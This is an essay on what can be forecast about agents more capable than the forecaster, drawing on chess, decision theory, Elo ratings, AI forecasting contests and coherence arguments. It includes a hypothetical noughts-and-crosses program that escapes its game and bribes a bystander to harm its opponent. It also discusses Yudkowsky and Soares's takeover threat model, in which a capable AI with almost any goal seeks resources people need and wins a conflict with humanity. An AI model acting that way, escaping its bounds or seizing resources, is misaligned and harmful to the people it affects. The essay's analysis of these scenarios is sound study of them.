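# What stays predictable about agents smarter than the forecaster

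## Why a more capable agent's moves are hard to forecast

People often have to forecast the behaviour of someone or something better than they are at the task. A novice watches a chess champion, a small investor trades against professionals, and engineers build AI systems that may outdo them. An agent is anything, living or not, whose behaviour makes sense as a choice of actions to bring about results it prefers. When an agent is more capable than the forecaster, its actions are harder to forecast than their result. A novice playing a chess champion, for example, can't predict the champion's next move but can be almost certain that the champion will win. Economists, game theorists, biologists and AI researchers have all found things that a forecaster can still know about a more capable agent, but none of them can predict its individual moves.

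Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, an entry in an online reference work on advanced AI, states that characters cannot be much smarter than their authors. It draws this rule from an account it reprints from *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*. In 1962, in his last year of high school, the science-fiction author planned a story about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. His sister found it dull, except for the chimpanzee that was to get the link first, so he wrote about the chimpanzee and left the important story, about the human, for later. When he once tried to write something like it, John W. Campbell, the editor who had bought the chimpanzee story, replied: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

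A fiction writer can make a character seem smarter than the writer by spending months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, picking only puzzles the character can solve, or deciding that a clever-sounding plan works. A forecaster may also get extra time, but can't pick the puzzles or decide which plans work, because that requires control over the world.

Vinge (1993) later wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that writers who tried to extrapolate technology "felt an opaque wall across the future". In 2003 he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world after superhuman minds is "intrinsically unknowable" to people who live before them. Campbell's letter doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because someone writing a story has to supply the character's thoughts and choices line by line, and a forecast can be made without them.

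### The copying argument

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. Anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. As Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out, its programmers could not play at that level, so they could not have known its moves in advance, although they did know that it would try to win.

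In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turned this into a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict such a system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

The argument holds only for a forecaster who predicts precisely and consistently, by skill alone, in a domain where good decisions are hard to find. Yampolskiy grants that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. A club player may often guess a grandmaster's next move without playing as well as a grandmaster, because the moves the club player misses decide games. A forecaster who has no idea which of 20 legal moves Deep Blue will choose can still be perfectly calibrated by giving each a 5 per cent chance, though a machine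 that picked its moves by those odds would lose.

A more serious objection is that a forecaster could predict an agent's moves by copying its computation. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and get its exact moves. In principle they could, and they would understand no more chess than before because the skill is in the program. Making the same decisions as an agent therefore doesn't require being as smart as it is. This is consistent with Arbital's claim, which is only that a programmer can't predict the moves without machine aid. In practice, the calculation would take too long. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, and a person who managed one position a second, without sleep, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

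Yampolskiy also relies on two results about computation. Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility is the idea that the only way to learn what some programs do is to run them. Rice's theorem shows that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. Neither result rules out predicting particular programs. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) accepts that engineers can fully verify a fixed noughts-and-crosses program from its source code. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom his earlier paper cites, found that some irreducible processes become predictable when the observer follows only the large-scale pattern.

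The copying argument also fails in noughts and crosses for another reason. Most adults who have played a few games know perfect play, so a superhuman opponent can't surprise them with a better move. *What is Vinge's principle?* offers a rough test, which is that the argument applies in domains where people keep discovering better strategies, such as chess. But even a simple game stops being simple if a player can act outside it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* imagines a noughts-and-crosses program that turns its own transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

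Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an agent surprises a forecaster in proportion to how much smarter it is. I doubt this holds in general, and noughts and crosses is a counterexample. Surprise is also poor evidence of ability, since an incompetent program can baffle people by searching among options they would never consider.

"Smarter" always means smarter than a particular forecaster at a particular thing. Kasparov's moves baffle a novice more than they baffle a rival grandmaster. The same Arbital article notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and upset the board. An agent can be much better at some things than at others. Vinge distinguished minds that only think faster from minds that think better, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight. A forecaster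 can match an agent that is only faster by taking more time, if the forecast may arrive late.

### What a forecaster can do without

An agent's goal is a result that it prefers to the alternatives. Utility is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers a result, and it need not involve pleasure. Actions rarely have certain results, so the agent chooses between them by expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

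Suppose a chess player values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0. A sharp move offers a 50 per cent chance of winning, 30 per cent of drawing and 20 per cent of losing, which gives an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65. A quiet move offers 20, 75 and 5 per cent, which gives 0.575, so the player chooses the sharp move. If a draw is enough to win the title, a draw is also worth 1, and the player chooses the quiet move because it now scores 0.95 and the sharp move 0.80.

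To forecast the move, a forecaster needs to know the player's goal and how likely each move is to achieve it. The goal is often easy to learn, here from the tournament table, but the better player estimates those probabilities more accurately than the forecaster does.

Four kinds of forecast do not require predicting the agent's moves. One is an outcome forecast, which predicts the result but not the route to it. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but expects to arrive, knowing only that the friend wants to get there, drives competently and knows the roads.

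A forecaster can also predict a tendency. One reader replied to Yudkowsky with the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but it will run for more of the night than of the day.

The third kind is a pattern across many agents. Supermarket queues stay roughly equal in length because shoppers look for the shortest one, even if nobody can guess which queue the next shopper will join. The fourth kind is a bound, which rules out some results whatever the agent tries. For example, a friend who has just started driving from a town 200 miles away will not arrive within half an hour.

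The airport forecast fails if the friend secretly wants the visitor to miss the flight. The bound doesn't depend on motive, so it fails only if the forecaster is wrong about the world, for example if the town is really 20 miles away.

Vinge's critics used the same methods to argue against his idea of an opaque wall. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected competing superintelligent agents to be partly predictable from economic rationality, and Michael Nielsen, who proposed to start by excluding whatever the laws of physics forbid. Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, opened the debate to an email list in September 1998, where Finney (1998) argued that people may be like ants to such minds, but ants successfully predict some aspects of human behaviour.

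### Can anyone foresee new knowledge?

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more sweeping objection. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his 1957 claim to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that nobody can. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge, so no such method can predict the future course of history. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which closely resembles the copying argument, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it.

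The physicist David Deutsch holds a similar view and calls forecasts that depend on knowledge nobody yet has "prophecy". On this view, Deep Blue is a bad counterexample because a program that searches through chess positions creates no knowledge. Kasparov is a better one because he comes up with new ideas that nobody can list beforehand, yet a novice can still predict losing to him. A forecaster can know general facts about a system that creates knowledge, such as its goals and past performance, without knowing what it will create.

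Defenders of Deutsch reply that chess is a narrow field, and that success there is weak evidence about forecasts that depend on wholly new kinds of knowledge. That seems fair. Someone in the eleventh century could reasonably have guessed that later people would find better ways to cool a house, but would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. They would also have been wrong to declare that no house could ever be cooler than the river. So the objection mostly weakens bounds that rest on a list of known methods. It weakens claims about tendencies much less, which is why some readers defend Marx by saying that he described tendencies and made no unconditional predictions. The online magazine Mises Wire mentions this defence before setting it aside.

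Popper's second worry was about unique processes. Farnam Street quotes his remark that even the closest study of one developing caterpillar won't help us predict that it will turn into a butterfly. That is true if we have seen only one caterpillar, but a naturalist who has watched others can predict it easily. How well people can forecast a new and more capable agent therefore depends a lot on whether it belongs to a class they have already watched, such as expert players, firms or evolved organisms.

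An agent that hears a forecast can also defy it, an argument that appears in Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011). Even a stubborn child can do this, so it doesn't require great intelligence. It also doesn't undermine every forecast. For example, a friend driving a visitor to the airport has no reason to turn around on learning that the visitor expects to get there.

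### What counts as a fair test

A forecast about a more capable agent deserves credit if it came before the outcome, was specific enough to be proven wrong, and did better than a naive forecast. The second requirement comes from Popper. *An Examination of Sir Karl Popper's Political Philosophy* (1976) quotes his view that a theory's scientific status depends on whether evidence could refute it.

Yudkowsky uses a chess example to show how a claim about ability can help predict an outcome without helping predict the moves. Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. A weak player trying to guess the best move would make identical predictions for both men, so knowing that Kasparov is the better player wouldn't change the predicted moves. It would raise the probability of a Kasparov win and lower that of a draw or a loss. A vast number of possible final positions would count against the claim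 that he is better. A reader replied with the example of a pinball, which everyone knows will end up in the hole at the bottom, but gravity and the slope of the table explain that without assuming the ball is intelligent.

A forecaster's score can depend heavily on the naive forecaster it is compared with. Suppose a forecaster gives Kasparov an 80 per cent chance of winning, and he wins. One standard score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the forecaster's probability to the naive forecaster's. If the naive forecaster gave a third each to win, draw and loss, the score is log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.333), or about 1.26 bits. If the naive forecaster knew Kasparov's record and gave him a 75 per cent chance, the same forecast scores only about 0.09 bits.

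Although Vinge described the future as unknowable, he made a forecast that can be tested in this way. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The early limit held, but many people in 1993 would have predicted the same, so it is only weak evidence of his foresight. The later limit is a stronger test. Vinge also reported Charles Platt's jibe that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a naive forecaster who took the jibe seriously would have bet against that limit.

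## Forecasting results and errors from an agent's goals and knowledge

People usually predict how a process will end by following it step by step, but some processes allow a shortcut. *Belief in Intelligence* describes a coin that lies heads up on a table and turns over once a minute. After a hundred minutes it shows heads again because a hundred is even, so nobody has to picture each turn. The same reasoning gives the coin's face at any minute before then. The airport forecast is stranger because it doesn't reveal which turns the driver will take, and the visitor can make it without knowing where in the city the drive begins.

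To forecast an outcome this way, a forecaster needs to know the agent's goal, the domain it acts in and how skilled it is there. Mistakes about the goal cause the worst errors. A forecast that Kasparov will beat Mr G, the lesser grandmaster, becomes slightly less reliable if Kasparov has a cold. But if somebody has paid Kasparov to lose, the forecast will be wrong, and his skill makes his loss even more certain.

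### Measuring skill

The blogger XiXiDu, in *The Futility of Intelligence*, objects that calling an agent intelligent predicts nothing unless one can also say how its intelligence works. XiXiDu argues that the claim "an AI will use its superior intelligence to gain power" would convey just as much with "magic" in place of "intelligence". A reader replied that saying a cheetah won a race because it is fast leaves out its muscles and metabolism, but does rule out a head start or lazy rivals as the reason. It also gives a reason to bet on the cheetah in the next race.

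That answer needs a measure of speed other than the one win. Another reader imagined a general who wins four even battles in a row and takes this as proof of genius, although one in sixteen ordinary generals would win all four by luck. If half of all generals are skilled enough to always win, and the rest win half the time, the chance that this one is skilled is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/16), or about 94 per cent. If only one in a hundred is that skilled, the chance is about 14 per cent.

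Chess players leave a much longer record than generals do. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, turns that record into a rating. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw 0.5. Equal players each expect 0.5. A player who is 400 points ahead expects 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91 points a game, and one who is 800 points ahead expects 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.99. An expected score isn't quite a chance of winning. A player could average 0.91 by winning 91 games in a hundred and losing nine, or by winning 82 and drawing 18.

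After each game, a player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a constant. If the constant is 10, a favourite with a 400-point lead gains 0.9 points by winning and loses 9.1 by losing. Calculating the ratings doesn't require looking at the moves, so someone who can't play chess can forecast results between players much stronger than they are.

The formula assumes that one number describes a player's strength against every opponent. If Anna is 400 points ahead of Ben and Ben is 400 ahead of Carl, Anna must be 800 ahead of Carl, even if the two have never played. The assumption fails when a player has a weakness that only some opponents know how to attack. Amateurs have used such weaknesses to beat Go programs that defeat champions.

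### The random imitator

Suppose a weak player assigns a probability to every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns. Arbital describes a hypothetical second program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. In any position, the weak player's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs.

If moves that lose the game hold a tenth of the probability on each list, RandomBlue has a 10 per cent chance of a losing blunder at every move, and its chance of getting through 40 moves without one is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 per cent. Deep Blue avoids nearly all of those blunders. The weak player should therefore expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, despite having identical move forecasts for the two.

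The weak player's lists can still be well calibrated. Some of the moves the player gives a 5 per cent chance are brilliant and some are terrible, and the player can't tell which. Deep Blue plays the brilliant ones more than 5 per cent of the time and the terrible ones hardly ever, so the errors cancel out. A stronger player's lists would contain fewer blunders and so make a better imitator. If each move had a 1 per cent chance of being a blunder, RandomBlue would play 40 moves without one about 67 per cent of the time.

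A reasoner with unlimited computing power could turn forecasts of every move into a forecast of the game by multiplying the probabilities along every possible game. If its move forecasts for the two programs were the same, its forecasts of the result would be too. No person can do that calculation, so the weak player has to rely on separately knowing that Deep Blue chooses a move because it helps to win.

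The two programs also differ in what a surprising move means. Say that one of them gives up its queen for no visible reason. Before the move, the weak player would have put the chance that this sacrifice was the best move at 5 per cent, and the chance that it was a blunder at 95 per cent. If Deep Blue always plays such a sacrifice when it is best, and only one time in a hundred when it is a blunder, the chance that it is best rises to

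0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84.

RandomBlue is equally likely to play the sacrifice whether it is good or bad, so the chance that it is good stays at 5 per cent. The surprise should make Deep Blue's supporters more hopeful and RandomBlue's less so. The move the weak player expected from Deep Blue may also have been worse than it looked.

### Mistakes an agent will avoid

The reasoning about the queen relies on Deep Blue rarely making a mistake that the weak player could have spotted. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* formalizes this assumption by defining an agent as instrumentally efficient, relative to a forecaster and within a domain, if it achieves its own goals at least as well as the best plan the forecaster can think of would.

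This gives the forecaster a minimum for the agent's expected success. If a visitor can find a route to the airport that averages 40 minutes, a driver who is efficient relative to the visitor and wants to arrive quickly will average no more than 40 minutes. The driver may use that route or a faster one that the visitor doesn't know.

Arbital applies the idea to an imaginary machine that wants only to make paperclips. Someone predicts that the machine will follow a plan that yields a thousand paperclips, but the forecaster notices another plan that would yield two thousand. The forecaster should reject the prediction but can't conclude that the machine will follow the second plan, because a third may yield even more. If the machine does follow the first plan, either that plan is better than it looked or the second has a flaw the forecaster missed.

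Few agents meet this standard outside a narrow domain. A perfect noughts-and-crosses player meets it within that game. A good chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary person, who will never find a better move by studying the board, but Arbital's entry did not make this claim about a grandmaster with hours to think. Companies fall well short of the standard. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive whom investors had considered a mistake for years. Those investors could see the error but couldn't make money by correcting it, whereas a trader who spots a mispriced share can. One reader estimated that when Google Maps gives directions that look stupid, there is about a 40 per cent chance they are wrong.

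Another reader argued that hardly any important claim about AI needs this assumption, because most discussion concerns systems that are better than people at some things and worse at others, and nothing special happens to their safety or economic value when they become better at everything. A reply conceded that people often assume efficiency when a much weaker assumption would support their conclusion. For instance, a chess program's rating is enough to predict that it will win. Assuming efficiency is more useful for rejecting a forecast in which a capable agent overlooks something obvious, but only in a domain where the agent has a record.

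### When more knowledge helps

A more capable agent often knows more as well, and two theorems support the common-sense expectation that this will help it. David Blackwell (1953) showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when adding noise to the first could produce the second. I. J. Good (1967) proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* that someone who maximises expected utility can't expect to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing.

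A driver can take a motorway or a back road. The motorway takes 30 minutes when clear and 70 when blocked, and has a 30 per cent chance of being blocked. The back road always takes 45 minutes. Without further information, the motorway is better, averaging 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 42 minutes. With a free and accurate traffic report, the driver takes the motorway when it is clear and the back road otherwise, which averages 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 45 = 34.5 minutes.

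The general proof is that the driver could decide, before hearing the report, to take the motorway whatever it says, and would then do as well as with no report. Since that plan is available, the best plan that uses the report can't be worse. The theorem is about averages, as the driver judges them beforehand, so a report that is usually right may still lead the driver to take the slower road on a particular day.

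The proof also assumes that the report changes nothing except what the driver knows. This assumption can fail when other people react to the report. Suppose a farmer earns 100 in a year without frost and nothing in a year with frost. The two are equally likely, and the farmer's utility is the square root of income. Without insurance, the farmer's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. An insurer offers a policy that costs 50 and pays 100 after a frost. With the policy, the farmer has an income of 50 either way, which gives a utility of about 7.07.

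If the farmer secretly gets a perfect frost forecast, the theorem holds. The farmer buys the policy only when frost is coming, and expected utility rises to about 8.54. But if the insurer finds out that the farmer has the forecast, it will realise that anyone who still wants the policy is about to claim on it, and will stop selling at that price. The farmer's expected utility then falls back to 5, which is lower than with no forecast at all. So a forecaster can expect better information to help an agent acting alone, but has to consider what the other side knows before expecting it to help an agent who is bargaining.

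### Deferring to a better-informed agent

Arbital has a matching definition for beliefs. An agent is epistemically efficient, relative to a forecaster and within a domain, if the forecaster can't predict the direction of the errors in its estimates. The agent may still make large errors. Even a superintelligence may not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but a person shouldn't expect its estimate to be 10 per cent too high. If the person had a good reason to expect that, the agent could use the same reason to correct its estimate. Economists make a similar claim about the short-run prices of heavily traded shares.

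A forecaster who treats an agent this way has to follow an averaging rule. Suppose the forecaster gives an event a 60 per cent chance and will adopt whatever probability a better-informed agent announces. The forecaster expects the agent to say either 90 per cent or 20 per cent. If x is the chance of hearing 90, then

0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.6,

so x = 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Any other value would be inconsistent. Someone who thought it 80 per cent likely that the agent would say 90 would expect its estimate to average 76 per cent, and ought to have moved to 76 already.

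The forecaster can therefore be sure that the agent will disagree, but the expected difference between their estimates is zero. Here, the agent's estimate will be either 30 points higher or 40 points lower. The forecaster can also work out how much deferring to the agent would reduce the expected error. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. At 60 per cent, the expected error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. After deferring, it is 4/7 × 0.09 + 3/7 × 0.16 = 0.12, or half as much.

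Deferring to the agent presupposes that it reports honestly, is answering the same question, and has already taken into account everything relevant that the forecaster knows. A weather service may predict rain better than anyone, but a person who can see a black cloud over the next hill has information that wasn't in the morning bulletin. A good record of calibration isn't enough to justify deferring either. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a service that always forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain would be perfectly calibrated, but anyone could make a better forecast by looking at the sky.

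An Arbital reader tried to prove that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. The proof assumes that a superintelligence corrects any bias it knows about, and that it is better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. If a person could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could too, and would have removed it. The conclusion follows, but the second premise assumes most of it. We would have to test whether a real agent predicts its own errors better than outsiders do, and the answer may differ between tasks.

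### How AI forecasters compare with people

Some of the best evidence about whom to defer to comes from contests in which people and AI systems assign probabilities to the same future events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that these contests compare forecasters with one another because a hit rate depends on how easy the questions are.

The forecasting website Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the summer 2026 round, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found the professionals ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question. This was a statistical tie, because if the teams were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 93 per cent of the time. The gap had been much wider a year earlier.

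| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals (0 = equal) |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Four of the ten human professionals beat every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places on the combined leaderboard, down from nine the season before. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so someone who deferred to the bots as a group would have done far worse than someone who deferred only to the best ones.

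Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup, open to people and machines. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, with an AI third. An AI won for the first time in September (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the leaderboard on 20 August, when bots were already first, fourth and fifth. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, had written a year earlier that such systems couldn't compete with the best people. Luck plays a large part in a single cup, though, so the averages over many questions are better evidence of skill.

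A third comparison supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events and require more judgment than questions about data series. But the superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those to later questions, so the comparison becomes less reliable as time passes.

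A person with no special forecasting skill would do well to defer to either the professionals or the best bots on questions like these. The professionals have less reason to defer to the bots, because two forecasters who score about equally may each account for something the other missed. In that case, neither should simply adopt the other's forecast.

### Errors that people can still see

A model that does well on hard questions can still get easy ones wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 AI models on questions such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions and put each question to each model six times. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all 16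 answers right if it tried each question in a set four times. The same five models averaged 85.8 per cent on this measure.

The drop would have been larger if errors were random. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 per cent of the time, so random errors would have given it a score of about 70 per cent (0.978^16). It scored 92.4 per cent because its errors fell repeatedly on the same few questions. Different models also tend to fail the same questions. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 wrong answers out of 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced 11.

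Even the content of some of these errors is predictable. In about 8 per cent of the wrong answers, a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading what the question said. Anyone who knows the original riddle can guess the wrong answer in advance, so on altered riddles those models aren't epistemically efficient relative to an attentive person.

People's own sense of difficulty is a poor guide to where a model will make errors. Kelly and colleagues found that human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64) across 19 kinds of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest tasks, though people found them easy. About 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, and more reasoning did little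 to prevent these errors. Switching Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its 16-answer score from 55 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on visual ones.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier test group had got wrong, so the results are a poor measure of how often models err in everyday use. People who worked alone with pen and paper correctly answered 90.8 per cent of the sets' original questions, below the single-try scores of the best models. An agent can be more accurate than a person on average and still make errors that the person would catch.

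### Easy calls and hard calls

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the distinction between results and routes to the future of AI. They argue that an end state can be easy to predict even when the path to it is hard to predict. Nobody can say where each molecule will go when an ice cube drops into hot water, but the ice will melt. Their other example is a strong chess program. They think it is easy to predict that humanity would lose a conflict with a much more capable AI, but hard to predict the date or the exact course of events.

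The ice cube and the chess program are predictable for different reasons. Ice melts because nearly every possible arrangement of the molecules ends in liquid water, which takes no goal or skill. The chess program wins because it picks moves that lead to a win, even though most sequences of legal moves don't. The claim about AI depends on the same kind of reasoning as the chess prediction.

The main objection to this reasoning is that it requires a known goal and a domain where skill decides the result, as in chess. The goal of a future AI is much less clear, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves argue that training will produce preferences that nobody chose or can foresee. They respond that an AI with almost any goal would want resources that people need, but this is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. In a 2025 review, the philosopher William MacAskill objected to their comparison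 between training and evolution because developers can observe and shape an AI's behaviour in ways that evolution never could with humans. If developers do this well enough, a conflict over resources between AI and people may never start.

The forecast also depends on the size of the skill gap. Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk*, *More Was Possible* (2025), criticizes the book's argument for relying on a sudden leap in AI ability that the book does little to defend. If ability grows more gradually, people and earlier AI systems would face a gap closer to 200 rating points than 800, and at 200 points the weaker side's expected score is still about 0.24 per game.

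Luck and limited information can shrink the advantage of even an enormous gap in skill. Suppose a coin flip decided half of all chess games. A player 800 points ahead would then expect 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.745 points a game, and more skill could raise that only to 0.75. War and politics involve more luck than chess, though nobody knows how much. But a very capable agent might avoid contests decided by luck and look for ones where skill counts, which the chess player can't do.

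Each gain in ability may also bring less benefit than the last. A reader of *The Futility of Intelligence* imagined a visitor from a world where people live to 140 and can hold twice as many things in mind. The visitor might take over the Earth. But if the most useful knowledge is already within ordinary people's reach, the visitor might instead get arrested at a rally, appear briefly in the news and never be heard of again. Another reader replied that a dog will only wag its tail if you read it Clausewitz's *On War*. People beat dogs at chess and submarine warfare without having evolved for either, and the reader saw no reason why the advantage of greater intelligence should stop at the human level. The example is good evidence that a large enough gap can decide contests the weaker side doesn't even understand, but weaker evidence about how large the gap has to be, because no living species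 falls between dogs and people in its ability to play chess.

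## What consistency and past behaviour reveal about later choices

Few agents say what they want, so a forecaster usually has to infer an agent's goal from its past behaviour. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described how people do this every day. To predict a neighbour or a chess program, they ask what the agent probably believes, given what it has observed, and what it probably wants. They then expect it to do whatever would best serve those wants if its beliefs were true. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and contrasted it with predicting an alarm clock from its design, by assuming it works as its maker intended.

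*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description is useful if it predicts what bears will do, whether or not they have beliefs. But a bear that responds to cold and a bear that responds to short days behave alike in every normal winter, and would behave differently only in an unusually warm one.

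In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), the economist Herbert Simon describes an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path looks complicated, but most of the complication comes from the ripples and pebbles in its way. Someone with a map of the beach who knows where the nest is could forecast much of the path without studying the ant's nerves. Simon thought that the behaviour of any well-adapted system, including a person, mostly reflects its goal and its surroundings as long as it can handle the task. When a task exceeds its abilities, its behaviour reveals its inner workings, just as overloading a bridge reveals the properties of its materials.

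### Paying for nothing

A forecaster can infer an agent's goal from its past choices only if those choices are consistent. Suppose a collector owns painting A, prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay at least a dollar for each improvement. A dealer offers C in exchange for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The collector accepts each offer and ends up with A again, three dollars poorer. The dealer can repeat this cycle, which philosophers call a money pump, until the collector runs out of money.

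The coherence argument generalises from such cases. According to this argument, an agent with inconsistent preferences is vulnerable to sure losses, so a capable agent will remove the inconsistencies and act as if it maximises expected utility.

The simple pump works only on a collector who doesn't look ahead. Suppose the collector knows that the dealer will make these three offers and that a single refusal ends the trading. At the last offer, the collector would give up B for A. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore mean ending up with A, which the collector likes less than C, so the collector refuses and keeps C. The dealer earns one dollar for a swap the collector wanted. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes more elaborate pumps that also work on agents who plan ahead.

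John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem about consistent choice in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are lists of possible results with a probability for each, and it makes four assumptions about an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
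- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it still does after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

By the theorem, one can assign every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary, as with temperature, so doubling every number or adding ten to each doesn't change which lottery ranks higher.

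This lets a forecaster predict choices the agent has never faced. Suppose someone prefers Rome to Paris and Paris to staying at home, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Paris and a 60 per cent chance of Rome, with home as the alternative. If Rome has a utility of 1 and home 0, then Paris has 0.6. Suppose this person must then choose between a 70 per cent chance of Paris and a 45 per cent chance of Rome, again with home as the alternative. The first is worth 0.42 and the second 0.45, so the forecaster predicts that they will choose the gamble on Rome.

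People often break these rules. The economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that many violate independence when one of the options is certain. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers describe how to test whether language models break the rules too. To check completeness, they ask each question twice with the options swapped, and count a changed answer or a refusal to decide as a violation. To check independence, they look for preferences that reverse when both lotteries are mixed with a third.

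### Does avoiding losses make an agent predictable?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that the coherence argument rules out no behaviour at all. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches in exactly that way and 0 to every other history. Such a function exists for any behaviour, including the collector's.

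One reply is that forecasters don't use functions like that. If utility depends only on which painting the collector owns and how much money is left, and more money is better, no utility function fits someone who pays three dollars to get back to A. The claim that an agent maximises expected utility then yields predictions that can fail. But those predictions come mostly from the restriction on what the agent cares about, and the forecaster needs separate evidence for that restriction.

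The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection to the argument in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes consistent preferences and doesn't address sure losses, so the case for consistency depends on money pumps. Thornley argues that these fail against an agent with incomplete preferences. Say a traveller can't rank a week in the mountains against a week by the sea, even when 50 dollars is added to the mountain holiday. The traveller might swap the mountain holiday and the 50 dollars for the sea, then swap the sea for the mountain holiday alone, and so lose 50 dollars.

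The traveller can avoid the loss by never choosing something worse than an option already turned down. This rule blocks the second swap without requiring the traveller to rank mountains against sea. It also makes the traveller harder to forecast, because the response to an offer now depends on earlier offers. Adam Bales likewise concluded in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that avoiding exploitation doesn't require acting like an expected-utility maximiser.

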